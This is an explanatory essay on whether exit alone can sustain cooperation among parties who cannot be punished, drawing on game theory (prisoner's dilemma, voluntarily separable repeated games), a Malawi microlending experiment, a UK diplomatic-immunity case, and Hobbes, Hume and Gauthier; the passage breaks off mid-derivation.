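# Cooperation without punishment: when leaving a bad partner is enough

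## What does it mean to be beyond punishment, and what can a partner still do?

Theories of cooperation between self-interested parties have mostly relied on punishment. People keep agreements because they expect a fine, a lawsuit, or a partner who cheats back if they break them. Some partners can't be punished in any of these ways, but the people they cheat can still refuse to deal with them again. The question is whether that refusal alone gives such partners a reason to cooperate. Exit here means ending dealings with a partner without doing them any harm beyond the loss of the relationship. A sanction is a harm or penalty on top of that loss.

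The Malawi Rural Finance Corporation, a government-owned microlender, had partners of this kind. It lent seed and fertiliser to paprika growers and tried to refuse new loans to those who had not repaid old ones, but it could not reliably identify them. Many people in the region had no formal identity papers, so the lender relied on its loan officers' memories, and the median officer had spent only two years at the branch. A defaulter could wait for a new officer and apply again under another name. Giné, Goldberg and Yang (2012), in *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification*, had no systematic count of how many did so, but anecdotes had convinced the lender's managers that it was a major problem.

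The three economists then ran an experiment in which they fingerprinted a random selection of loan applicants. The sample was 214 farming clubs with 3,206 farmers, according to J-PAL's *Borrower Responses to Fingerprinting for Loan Enforcement in Malawi*. They also used the farmers' characteristics to predict who would default. In the riskiest fifth, fingerprinted borrowers had repaid an average of 92.2% of the loan two months after the due date, compared with 66.7% for those who weren't fingerprinted. Fingerprinting made no difference to repayment among the other borrowers.

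A fingerprint takes nothing away from a defaulter. It let the lender recognise him, so that refusing the next loan would fall on the right person. (The growers also heard that other lenders might see their records, so the experiment cannot separate the fear of losing one lender from the fear of losing several.)

### Why some cheats are out of reach

The Malawian defaulter escaped because his partner could not identify him. The same thing happens online. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, point out that people who can change identities at will can misbehave without damaging their reputations.

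Other cheats are known by name but have left. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) gives the examples of a worker who shirks, quits and finds a new employer, and of a borrower who defaults and moves to another city. Leaving protects them only as long as their new partners don't learn what they did, for instance through a call from the new employer to the old one.

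A cheat may be too strong to punish even when the victim knows who he is and where he lives, and that strength can be legal as well as physical. The Asian Development Bank's *Basfar v. Wong (United Kingdom)* summarises the allegations of Ms Wong, a domestic worker in the United Kingdom. She alleged that a diplomat, Mr Basfar, confined her to his house, made her work long hours without days off, and for seven months paid her nothing except one lump sum that covered a fraction of her wages. She escaped and in 2018 brought a claim for the wages. As UK Human Rights Blog's *Basfar v Wong* (2022) recounts, he answered that diplomatic immunity barred the claim, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed. A majority of the UK Supreme Court disagreed. Taking her account as true for the purpose of deciding the point, it held that exploiting a worker in servitude for profit is a commercial activity,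 which immunity does not cover. Immunity still covers a diplomat's ordinary employment of domestic staff, so the judgment is much less help to a cleaner whose diplomat employer merely underpays her.

Finally, some people have nothing anyone could take. A court can order a penniless debtor to pay, but it will collect nothing. Lenders usually deal with this by demanding collateral, which does not work when borrowers own nothing to pledge. But a person with no property may still have a great deal to lose if the partnership is his only source of income. Losing his partner can then hurt him even though a fine cannot, which is one reason to consider exit separately from punishment.

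### The temptation to cheat, in numbers

The usual model of this temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. A player gets *g* for defecting against a partner who cooperates, *c* if both cooperate, *d* if both defect, and *l* for cooperating with a partner who defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *g* > *c* > *d* > *l*. The running example uses 5, 3, 1 and 0.

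| A player's own payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | *c* = 3 | *l* = 0 |
| Player defects | *g* = 5 | *d* = 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does: 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if not. Two players who meet once and care only about their own payoffs will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. (Taking turns at cheating each other would not help. It yields an average of 2.5.)

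Now suppose that the same two players meet again and again and neither can leave. After each round there is a probability *q* that the pair has another one. Let both follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect for ever. A player who always cooperates with such a partner can expect

*c* + *qc* + *q*²*c* + … = *c* / (1 − *q*).

A player who cheats gets *g* once and then *d* in every later round, because the partner now defects and the best reply to that is to defect too:

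*g* + *qd* + *q*²*d* + … = *g* + *qd* / (1 − *q*).

Cooperation pays when the upper sum is at least as large as the lower one. Multiplying both by (1 − *q*) gives *c* ≥ (1 − *q*)*g* + *qd*, and rearranging gives

*q* ≥ (*g* − *c*) / (*g* − *d*).

With the running numbers, this threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or one half. If the chance of another round is 0.8, steady cooperation is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9. If the chance is 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so the threat doesn't deter cheating.

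One half is also the best that the two players can manage using only their moves in the game. A player can guarantee himself at least 1 a round by defecting, so no partner can hold him below that. The partner also has good reason to carry out the threat, since against someone who will defect forever, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0.

Grim trigger deters cheating only because the cheat gets 1 instead of 3 in later rounds, so it works only if the cheat stays. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara study what happens when players can leave. In their model, either player can end the partnership after any round and return to the matching pool, where players without partners are paired at random and nobody knows a new partner's past. Each player survives to the next round with probability δ, so a pair in which both want to stay lasts with probability δ², which is the *q* of the calculation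 above. The threshold of one half would then require each player to survive with a probability of about 0.71. But meeting that threshold is no longer enough to deter cheating. If everyone opens by cooperating, a player can take 5, leave before the old partner can retaliate, and take 5 from the next partner (hit-and-run).

In this model, the rest of society can't punish a cheat either. Game theorists have studied a rule under which a victim starts to defect against everyone, the new victims do the same, and defection spreads until it reaches the player who began it. *Efficiency and Diversity in Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2006), which sets out an earlier version of the model, explains that this rule fails in a large society whose members die and are replaced, because the defection never gets back to the original cheat.

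### What the cheated partner can do

A victim can defect in return without outside help, but only if they interact with the cheat again. The victim also needs to be right about what happened, because an otherwise good partner may have made a mistake or been too ill or too poor to reciprocate this time. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* describes the risk that the partner responds to retaliation with more defection and both lose a worthwhile relationship.

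A sanction can work even if the partners never meet again. In the running example, cheating a cooperator earns 5 and honesty earns 3, so a penalty of more than 2 removes the temptation to cheat. But somebody must find the cheat, have power over him, find something to take, and be willing to accept any losses from taking it, including from revenge. *To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) describes a pilot in which participants could add to or subtract from a partner's money and then had to play a second round with the same partner. Hardly any changed their partner's money, and when asked why, participants said they did not want to punish someone who could retaliate in the next round. Where partners are free to leave, a harsh response may also drive a basically decent partner towards somebody more forgiving.

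Complaining is easier. A complaint to the cheat works if he did not realise he was doing harm, or if he cares about the victim or the relationship. A complaint to an authority works only if the authority can compel him. Ms Wong faced this difficulty, as the courts were still deciding whether they could hear her claim four years after she brought it.

A cheated partner can still warn the cheat's future partners. They have to believe the warning, care about it, and be able to connect it with the person they are dealing with, so it depends on the cheat having a stable identity. Pseudonyms that are easy to change break that connection, though perhaps not as completely as one would think. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, accept that a person can shed a bad reputation by changing a pseudonym, but argue that people still want a good reputation under the names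 they use online. On that view, a seller who has spent years building up a well-regarded alias has something to lose, even if no customer ever learns who he is. The argument offers much less reassurance about someone who has just opened an account.

A victim can leave a cheat without being stronger than him or having access to a court, and whether or not he owns anything. But the victim needs a way out, which by her account Ms Wong did not have while she was confined, and somewhere tolerable to go. The victim must also be able to recognise the cheat if he returns. The Malawian lender could refuse a defaulter by name as often as it liked and still end up lending to him if it failed to recognise him.

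### Leaving to stop a loss and leaving to deter

These requirements are enough for protective exit, which is leaving to stop one's own losses. They are not enough for deterrent exit, in which leaving, or the prospect of it, makes cheating a worse choice than cooperating. Treating the two as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

Ana and Ben are traders in a large port. Ana has cooperated in every round and earned 0 each time, while Ben has defected in every round and earned 5. Ana can earn 1 a round working alone, so she leaves and is better off by 1 in every round from then on. Ben finds another trader who opens by cooperating, and earns 5 again. Leaving fully protects Ana but doesn't reduce Ben's earnings. He even does better than he would have if they had been unable to part and she had started to defect in return, which would have left him with 1 a round.

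Suppose instead that nobody else in the port will trade with Ben and that he too would earn 1 alone. When Ana leaves, he gets the same payoffs as a partner who faced grim trigger and could not leave, 5 once and 1 in each later round. If he foresees this, he does better to cooperate from the start whenever *q* is above one half. As in the other port, Ana has left without imposing any sanction.

The difference lies in Ben's outside option. A player's outside option is what they get after leaving or being left, whether alone or with a new partner. Ben's determines whether Ana's leaving deters him, but whether leaving protects her depends on her own. The two options can differ greatly, which is how the stronger player can come to cheat a partner who can only respond by leaving.

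Protective exit can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Giné and colleagues describe how lenders who cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones lend less overall. This limits the lenders' losses but leaves honest farmers short of fertiliser and improved seed. It also gives would-be defaulters little reason to repay, because a lender who cannot identify borrowers cannot reward a good record either.

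Biologists and psychologists draw a related distinction between partner control, which means changing a partner's behaviour by reward or sanction, and partner choice, which means choosing whom to deal with. Someone who punishes a cheat typically hopes to keep dealing with a reformed partner, whereas someone who leaves has often given up that hope. Martin and Cushman point out that the distinction is less clear once people use the threat of ostracism to change how a partner behaves. Protective exit is purely partner choice, while deterrent exit also acts as partner control, but only on partners who expect it and would mind.

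In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) describe two opposing effects of letting players end a partnership. A defector can leave to escape retaliation, but a cooperator can leave to get away from the defector, which helps discipline defectors. Less obviously, partner choice can also reduce help without any cheating in the ordinary sense. In the model of *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, individuals who can choose new partners have less stake in the ones they have. They usually help more when others can see them, because a reputation for helping attracts partners, but they help less when nobody can see them, because they can replace a partner in trouble instead of helping that partner.

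## Why would someone who cannot be punished keep an agreement?

Philosophers were arguing about the cheat who can't be caught long before game theorists described the prisoner's dilemma. In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, a young man named Glaucon makes the case for injustice, though he says he doesn't believe it and wants Socrates to refute it. In this view, the best thing is to wrong others and get away with it, and the worst is to be wronged and unable to retaliate. Most people can't have the first and fear the second, so they accept laws as a compromise, which anyone strong enough to refuse would reject.

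Glaucon's example is Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. Gyges uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would end up behaving the same way.

The ring hides what Gyges does. Glaucon then imagines a man who needs no ring because he has the greatest reputation for justice while doing the greatest wrongs. This man can trade with whomever he likes. Glaucon compares him with a just man whom everybody believes to be unjust, and who is tortured and impaled. People who choose their partners by reputation would pick the wrong man, so refusing to deal with cheats discourages cheating only as well as people can tell who the cheats are. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus admits that wickedness is often hard to hide, but he thinks that secret clubs and lessons in rhetoric would help to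 hide it.

Thomas Hobbes introduced a sceptic, the Foole, in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Other Laws of Nature*. The Foole accepts that people make covenants, that they sometimes break them, and that breaking them is called injustice. He asks whether injustice might still be reasonable when it benefits the person who commits it, given that it is rational for everyone to look after himself. He is thinking especially of prizes, such as a crown, so large that the winner can safely ignore other people's power as well as their disapproval.

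David Hume's "sensible knave", from the conclusion (Section IX) of the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), is less ambitious. He agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule and nearly always follows it, but he cheats when a single breach would add a lot to his fortune and do society little damage. He is probably the hardest of these characters to detect, because most of his good record is genuine.

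### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Hobbes doesn't count promises as covenants if neither side has any security that the other will perform. He asks only about someone whose partner has already performed, or someone whom a power can force to perform. Only the first case matters here, because in it the Foole has received the goods and nobody can make him pay.

Hobbes argues that without a common power to keep the peace, no one is strong or clever enough to survive without allies. A man who declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can expect no help from them, so a covenant-breaker can enter a society only "by the error of them that receive him". He can't reasonably rely on that error, and if they throw him out, he dies. Hobbes thinks breaking a covenant is unreasonable even for those who get lucky and prosper, because they could only have expected ruin.

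In this argument, the Foole's allies leave him, and the harm comes from the danger he was always in. Nobody fines him or takes revenge on him. This is what the previous section called deterrent exit.

How well this works depends on whether cheating is detected. Hobbes says that a man who breaks his covenant thereby declares that he thinks he may reasonably do so, but that is true only if he breaks it openly. Even if the victim of a secret cheat finds out, the cheat's next allies have to find out too.

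Other people's errors can also be predictable. Malawian borrowers who defaulted and then reapplied under new names were relying on lenders not to recognize them, which is the kind of error Hobbes thought no one could rely on.

Suppose that a cheat gains *b*, has a chance *k* of being excluded, and would lose *E* if excluded. Cheating is then a bad bet when *kE* > *b*. Hobbes's outcast loses his life, so *E* is enormous and even a small chance of discovery is enough to make cheating a bad bet. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 1,000, the chance need only exceed 0.2%. But if the loss is only 4, because the cheat can live tolerably without these particular partners, the chance must exceed one half. Most people whom a trading partner drops are closer to the second case.

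Hobbes has a separate answer for the Foole who wants a crown. A rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way. This warning is sensible for someone considering rebellion but has less force for a ruler who is already secure.

Hobbes also did not think that exclusion alone could hold a society together. In the same chapter, he calls for a power that can frighten people with punishments greater than anything they would gain by breaking their covenants. His reply to the Foole explains why it is reasonable to do one's part after the other party has done theirs, but someone still has to be willing to go first.

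### Gauthier moves the exclusion forward

Hobbes, discussing people who would break faith with heretics, remarks that a fault serious enough to excuse us from an agreement should have stopped us from making it. *Morals by agreement* (1986), by the philosopher David Gauthier, builds a theory around a similar thought. If people can tell who is likely to cheat, they can refuse to deal with him before he has done anything, so they don't have to find him again afterwards.

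*David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) describes Gauthier as giving the Foole a moral answer where Hobbes had given a political one. Hobbes wanted a sovereign to enforce agreements, while Gauthier thought that people who reasoned well about their own interests would come to hold themselves to them.

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever pays him best on each occasion. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people she expects to keep them too, as long as the arrangement leaves her better off than general non-cooperation would and its terms are roughly fair. With everyone else she behaves like a straightforward maximiser, so she isn't a pushover. (The economists Viktor Vanberg and Roger Congleton later simulated a relative of hers, which cooperates and leaves anyone who cheats it.)

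If two people know they are playing the last round of a series, a straightforward maximiser defects because his partner will have no chance to respond. A constrained maximiser still cooperates if she expects her partner to do the same, so she isn't just protecting her future income.

Gauthier gives 1 to a player who exploits a cooperator, 2/3 to each player if both cooperate, 1/3 to each if neither does, and 0 to the victim of exploitation. These payoffs are *g*, *c*, *d* and *l* on a different scale. He starts with people who can see each other's dispositions completely. Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* describes what follows as a competition between two arguments.

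The first argument is the usual one for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. The straightforward maximiser does at least as well as a constrained one whatever his partner does, and he gets 1 instead of 2/3 when his partner cooperates.

Gauthier rejects this argument because it treats the partner's behaviour as fixed. A partner who recognises a straightforward maximiser will not cooperate with him, so he never gets the payoff of 1. He gets 1/3 from everybody, while constrained maximisers get 2/3 from each other.

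### How good does recognition have to be?

Real people can't see into each other like this, but they aren't completely unreadable. Gauthier calls them "translucent". Constrained maximisers will sometimes fail to recognise each other and sometimes trust the wrong person. Whether their disposition still benefits them depends on how often they make each mistake.

Let *s* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *m* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let *x* be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward maximiser trusts him by mistake, so that he exploits her. In all other meetings neither side cooperates and both get *d*.

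A constrained maximiser starts from *d*, gains *c* − *d* whenever she finds her own kind, and loses *d* − *l* whenever she trusts a cheat. She can expect

*d* + *sm*(*c* − *d*) − (1 − *s*)*x*(*d* − *l*).

A straightforward maximiser also starts from *d*, and gains *g* − *d* whenever a constrained maximiser trusts him. He can expect

*d* + *sx*(*g* − *d*).

The first sum is larger than the second when

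*m*/*x* > (*g* − *d*)/(*c* − *d*) + [(1 − *s*)/*s*] × (*d* − *l*)/(*c* − *d*).

With Gauthier's payoffs, the first term on the right is 2 and the second is (1 − *s*)/*s*. If half the population are constrained maximisers, the second term is 1, so successful recognition must be more than three times as frequent as exploitation.

To check this, let *m* be 0.6 and *x* be 0.2, a ratio of three to one. Both dispositions then earn 0.4. If *x* falls to 0.1, the constrained maximiser earns about 0.42 and the straightforward maximiser about 0.37. If *x* rises to 0.3, the constrained maximiser earns 0.38 and the straightforward maximiser earns 0.43.

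| Share of constrained maximisers | *m*/*x* must exceed, with payoffs 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | *m*/*x* must exceed, with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The requirement is much harder to meet when cooperators are rare, because they seldom meet each other and constantly meet cheats. If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximisers, then with Gauthier's payoffs they must fall for fewer than one cheat in eleven, even if they always recognise each other. The first constrained maximiser in a population of opportunists can only lose. So the argument gives people a reason to remain cooperative in a fairly cooperative society, but it doesn't explain how such a society could begin.

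Constrained maximisers need to judge strangers with about 79% accuracy to reach a ratio of three to one, if each judges independently and is equally accurate about both types. Two of them cooperate only if both judge correctly, whereas a cheat needs only one person to misjudge him. At 75% accuracy, *m* is about 0.56 and *x* is 0.25, a ratio of 2.25, which is too low. At 80% the ratio is 3.2, which is just enough.

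This calculation leaves out meetings in which one constrained maximiser trusts the other but the other doesn't trust her. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) revises Gauthier's argument to allow for such accidental exploitation. With these payoffs, counting these meetings strengthens the case for constrained maximisation, lowering the break-even accuracy to 75%. One player gets 1 and the other gets 0, an average of 1/2, while mutual distrust would have given each 1/3.

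Franssen also argues, more damagingly, that Gauthier's reasoning holds only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, who don't choose rationally themselves. The formula does hold *s*, *m* and *x* fixed when it compares the newcomer's two options, but all three can change if everyone else is choosing too. For example, if nearly everybody becomes a constrained maximiser, checking strangers carefully may no longer be worth the effort. Then *x* rises, and cheating may become the better option again.

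### Why not fake it?

The knave will want to look like a constrained maximiser while acting like a straightforward one. Gauthier's condition already accounts for him, since every successful fake adds to *x*. If fakes succeed often enough, constrained maximisation is no longer the better strategy, and Gauthier would have to accept that. He replies that constrained maximisers have good reason to get better at reading people. That is true, but the knave has just as much reason to become a better actor. Which of them improves faster is an empirical question, and the answer presumably depends on how long people have known each other and how much they can find out.

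Hume has a different reply. Knaves intend to cheat moderately and in secret, but sooner or later they give in to a temptation they can't resist, and lose their reputation and all future trust. If each act of cheating carries a 5% chance of exposure, a knave has only about a 36% chance of remaining undiscovered after twenty acts. That should worry a habitual cheat, but it gives much less reason for caution to someone who plans to cheat once, for a very large sum, and then stop.

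### Why pay once the ship has sailed?

Suppose Ana sells Ben a cargo of cloth on credit because she judges, correctly, that he is a constrained maximiser. She then sails away for good, and nobody else knows about the debt. Ben has both the cloth and the money, and it is hard to see what he would gain by paying her.

Gauthier answers that if having a disposition is rational, acting on it is rational too. Ben got the cloth only because he was the kind of person who pays. If he had been the kind who reconsiders once the ship has gone, Ana would probably have noticed and sold to somebody else.

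As a general principle, this looks too strong. A shopkeeper may benefit from being disposed to burn down his own shop before paying protection money, because racketeers then leave him alone. If one turns up anyway, it is hard to believe that reason requires the shopkeeper to burn it down. A defender of Gauthier can point out that the shopkeeper's disposition has failed him, whereas Ben's got him what he wanted. But Ben keeps the cloth whether he pays or not, so it isn't clear why his disposition's past success should matter to him now.

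Philosophers still disagree about this step. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, argues that some actions can be rational even though they don't maximise the agent's utility. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier himself stopped defending his 1986 theory in 1993, and later replaced the idea that rationality is utility maximisation with a "resolute" way of deliberating, which involves making plans and sticking to them. He also decided that a theory of cooperation should start from an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, rather than from the prisoner's dilemma. This makes the problem easier, because *c* is greater than *g* in an assurance game, so someone who trusts his partner, unlike the Foole, has no temptation to cheat.

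A reason to be a cooperative person is different from a reason to cooperate on a particular occasion. Where recognition is good enough, Ben has a reason, before he meets Ana, to be someone who pays his debts. That doesn't obviously give him a further reason to pay once the cloth is in his warehouse and she is gone. If he is such a person, he will pay without a further reason, and if he isn't, it is too late for the argument to persuade him.

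This also shows how much Gauthier's argument depends on dispositions being stable. Suppose Ben sincerely means to pay when he shakes hands but can drop the intention as soon as the ship leaves. Ana could read him perfectly and still lose her money. Most people's character changes slowly enough for a good judge to learn something useful from it, but the argument offers little protection against someone who can change his character whenever it suits him.

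### Is self-interest the right kind of reason?

Even if all of this works, many people will feel that Ben has the wrong reason for paying. If he cheats Ana, the wrong seems to be that he has taken her money and broken his word. On Gauthier's account, his mistake is closer to a bad investment. The account also gives him no reason to be decent to anyone who has nothing to offer or withhold. Hume imagined creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment, and thought we would owe them kindness but not justice.

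Hobbes based his reply to the Foole on survival, but he also distinguished keeping covenants out of fear from being just. He calls a person who keeps them out of fear "guiltless", and says a just man scorns to owe his contentment to fraud. Hume goes further and makes this kind of motive his main answer to the knave. He argues that honest people feel an antipathy to treachery that no profit could outweigh, and that the knave has traded a good conscience for "worthless toys and gewgaws". But he concedes that a man who feels no such reluctance will be difficult to convince.

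Gauthier wants to persuade that man. Gauthier can agree that a decent person pays Ana for her sake while looking for a reason that doesn't depend on decency. Someone can have both kinds of reason, and people who cooperate for mutual benefit may come to care about each other. Uzan-Milofsky doubts that Gauthier finds a purely self-interested reason. She argues that he builds impartiality into his idea of a fully rational person, so the morality he claims to derive was there from the start. She thinks most people would follow their own interest if it conflicted with mutual advantage.

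Ana will do better with a partner who can't bear to cheat her than with one who became trustworthy because it benefited him. The second may be perfectly reliable where people judge each other well. But if he moves to a city full of strangers, where cheats often pass for honest traders, he no longer has a reason to stay trustworthy.

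## Can a cheat simply move on to the next partner?

In a city full of strangers, a cheat can take advantage of one partner and leave for another. Whether he has any reason to be honest depends on what he gives up by leaving. In the final version of their model, published in 2009, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara found that he can have a reason, but in the simplest case only if everyone, including honest people, begins every new partnership badly.

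Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2025), in *Conventions in Repeated Games with Endogenous Separation*, suggest that in most real-life repeated interactions, people can leave a partner and carry on with another.

### A society of strangers

In the model, players without a partner meet at random in the matching pool. After each round, both partners see what happened, and each decides whether to stay without knowing the other's decision. Either can end the partnership without penalty, and the society is so large that two players who part will never meet again.

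Each player survives a round with probability δ, so both members of a pair survive with probability *q* = δ². Newborn players replace those who die, and a player whose partner dies goes back to the pool. Death can stand for anything that removes players regardless of how they behave. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's Japanese book on the economics of voluntary relationships, *自発的関係社会の経済学* (2025), gives moving away and going bankrupt as examples. Players discount later rounds only for the chance that they won't survive to play them.

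Players can't refuse the partner they get from the pool, and they would have no grounds to, since they know nothing about a new partner's past. A strategy is therefore a plan for a single partnership, which a player restarts with each new partner. A plan is an equilibrium if, when everyone follows it, nobody could do better by following another.

### Why everyone can't cooperate from the start

Suppose that every player cooperates in the first round with each new partner, whatever they plan to do later. A player who defects in that round and leaves immediately gets *g*, because his partner cooperated. If he survives, he returns to the pool, meets another partner who cooperates in the first round, and gets *g* again. He earns *g* in every round of his life, and no strategy can earn more, because *g* is the highest payoff in the game.

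The other players get at most *c* in the first round of each partnership, so their average is below *g*. Any of them would do better by copying the cheat. Immediate cooperation by everyone is therefore not an equilibrium, which is the first lemma in Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara.

The proof doesn't use *q*, so even a *q* of 0.99 wouldn't help. It also doesn't matter what the honest players plan to do to a cheat after the first round.

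This is why tit-for-tat fails against a hit-and-run player. A player who follows tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so a cheat would not meet defection until round two, and by then he has left. Grim trigger fails for the same reason, and so does a threat to leave, since the cheat was leaving anyway. Kangas (2026), in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, proves a related result for players who try to fix how their own total payoff relates to their partner's. They can't count on later rounds to correct an imbalance in the current one, because the partner decides whether there will be any.

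If everyone plays hit-and-run instead, everyone gets *d*. This is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who is about to defect and leave. But a small group of players can do better by defecting in the first round, staying if the partner also defected, and cooperating from the second round on. When one of them meets a hit-and-run player, both get 1 and the hit-and-run player leaves, so they lose nothing by trying this. When two of them meet, they each get 1 in the first round and then 3 a round for as long as both live.

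A society in which everyone always defects but stays with partners who defect too is harder to change. A player who starts to cooperate in the second round still has the same partner, but the partner defects and the player gets 0. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara point out that a small group with a different strategy can't do better than the rest of this society. So strangers may never reach cooperation, even where it is possible.

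### How much does a cheat have to lose?

Suppose Ana and Ben now cooperate in every round, and each would leave if the other defected. Let *V* be Ben's expected total payoff over the rest of his life if he begins a round in a partnership like this, and let *W* be his expected total if he begins the round in the matching pool.

If Ben cooperates, he gets *c* now. With probability *q* both he and Ana survive, and he begins the next round with prospects worth *V*. With probability δ − *q* he survives but Ana doesn't, and he begins it in the pool. Cooperation is therefore worth

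*c* + *qV* + (δ − *q*)*W*.

If he cheats, he gets *g* now and, if he survives, begins the next round in the pool. Cheating is worth

*g* + δ*W*.

Subtracting one from the other, cheating doesn't pay when

*g* − *c* ≤ *q*(*V* − *W*).

The left side is what Ben gains this round by cheating. The right side is what he loses by having to start again, multiplied by the chance that he and Ana would otherwise still have been together. The chance is included because if Ana would have died anyway, Ben would have had to start again even if he hadn't cheated.

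When everyone cooperates from the start, a player in the pool is about to have a cooperative partner, even if he has just cheated, because nobody can tell cheats from newcomers. His prospects are therefore as good as Ben's. Then *V* equals *W*, the right side is zero, and any gain from cheating is worth taking, as in the first lemma.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara say a cheat suffers a social sanction with two parts. His partner leaves him, and a relationship with a stranger is worth less than the one he lost. Neither part is a sanction in the sense used here, because Ben returns to the pool on the same terms as someone whose partner has died. If the prospect of returning to the pool is enough to keep him honest, he has a reason to cooperate even though nobody can punish him.

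### A slow start with every partner

*W* has to be smaller than *V*, and in the simplest equilibrium with cooperation, a trust-building phase makes it so. Every new pair defects for *n* rounds and cooperates from round *n* + 1 on. If either player does anything else, the partnership ends.

Mutual defection is an odd way to build trust, and Graser and colleagues admit that the usual name for this phase may not fit very well. They explain that the trust comes from partners staying together because they expect to cooperate later. The phase also looks bleaker than it might in practice because players in this model have only two moves. In earlier models with more than two, partners could begin with a little cooperation and increase it gradually, as a supplier might start a new customer on small orders.

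To find how long the phase has to be, compare Ben's prospects with Ana to his prospects if he had just entered the pool. In the first round he would get *c* with Ana and *d* with a new partner, a difference of *c* − *d*. The same difference arises in the second round if his pair has survived, which has probability *q*, and in the third with probability *q*². After *n* rounds the new pair would be cooperating too, and the difference disappears. It also disappears if his partner dies, since he would then be in the pool either way. Adding up the rounds gives

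*V* − *W* = (*c* − *d*)(1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*ⁿ⁻¹).

Putting this into the condition for deterring a cheat gives

*q* + *q*² + … + *q*ⁿ ≥ (*g* − *c*)/(*c* − *d*).

In the running example, cheating raises a player's payoff by 2 and each round of trust-building lowers it by 2, so the right side is 1. One round of trust-building is never enough, because *q* is always below 1.

If *q* is 0.9, two rounds give 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is enough. A pair has an 81% chance of living to cooperate, and 81% of all rounds in the society are cooperative. The average payoff per round is

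(1 − *q*ⁿ)*d* + *q*ⁿ*c* = 0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.62.

A patient cheat could wait through both rounds of the phase, take 5 in the third round, leave, and do the same with his next partner. He would average about 2.20, which is less than an honest player gets. If the phase lasted only one round, cheating would do slightly better than honesty, with averages of about 2.89 and 2.80.

If *q* is 0.6, the sum is 0.96 after two rounds, just short of 1, and about 1.18 after three. But only about 22% of pairs survive three rounds, so the average payoff is 1.43. If *q* is 0.5, the sum is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never reaches 1, so no number of rounds is enough.

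| Pair survival probability *q* | Rounds of trust-building needed | Pairs that live to cooperate | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 | 98% | 2.96 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 81% | 2.62 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 64% | 2.28 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 49% | 1.98 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 22% | 1.43 |
| 0.51 | 5 | 3% | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | no length is enough | none | 1 |

In general, the sum can reach the required level only if *q* is greater than (*g* − *c*)/(*g* − *d*). The threshold is the same for grim trigger between two players who can't part, except that for them a *q* of exactly one half is enough. So free exit barely changes the *q* needed for cooperation, but it can lower the payoff from cooperating. At a *q* of 0.51, two players who can't part can get 3 in every round, while players who are free to leave average 1.07.

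Players gain nothing by departing from the plan in any other way. Someone who leaves during the phase has to start it again with a new partner. Someone who cooperates too early gets 0 instead of 1 and also loses the partner. Once cooperation has begun, someone who leaves an honest partner gives up 3 a round and goes back to earning 1 a round for another phase.

A harsher response to cheating wouldn't allow a shorter trust-building phase, because any partner who faced something worse than starting again would leave. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara therefore treat ending the partnership as the heaviest punishment available. They conclude that looking only at strategies that punish cheating this way is enough to find the best outcome a society can reach when everyone uses the same strategy.

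### Who pays for it

Nobody cheats in this equilibrium. Everyone in the matching pool is either a newborn or a player whose partner has died, so everyone who goes through the trust-building phase has done nothing wrong. With a *q* of 0.9, the average player lives for about 19.5 rounds, has about two partners, and spends nearly four rounds in trust-building. Compared with full cooperation, the phase lowers the average payoff by 0.38 a round, or about 13%. With a *q* of 0.6, it lowers the payoff by more than half.

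If Ben lost Ana, he would have to go through the phase again with a new partner, giving up the gains from cooperation for another two rounds. Nobody else receives what he gives up. The phase also doesn't reveal who is honest. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara contrast it with models in which people differ in character and a gradual start sorts the reliable from the unreliable. In their own model all the players are alike, and a patient cheat could sit through two rounds of mutual defection as easily as anyone else.

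Some cost is unavoidable as long as cheats and honest newcomers look the same and face the same prospects. Let *v* be the average payoff per round that a player entering the pool can expect. The condition for deterring a cheat then becomes

*v* ≤ [*c* − (1 − *q*)*g*]/*q*.

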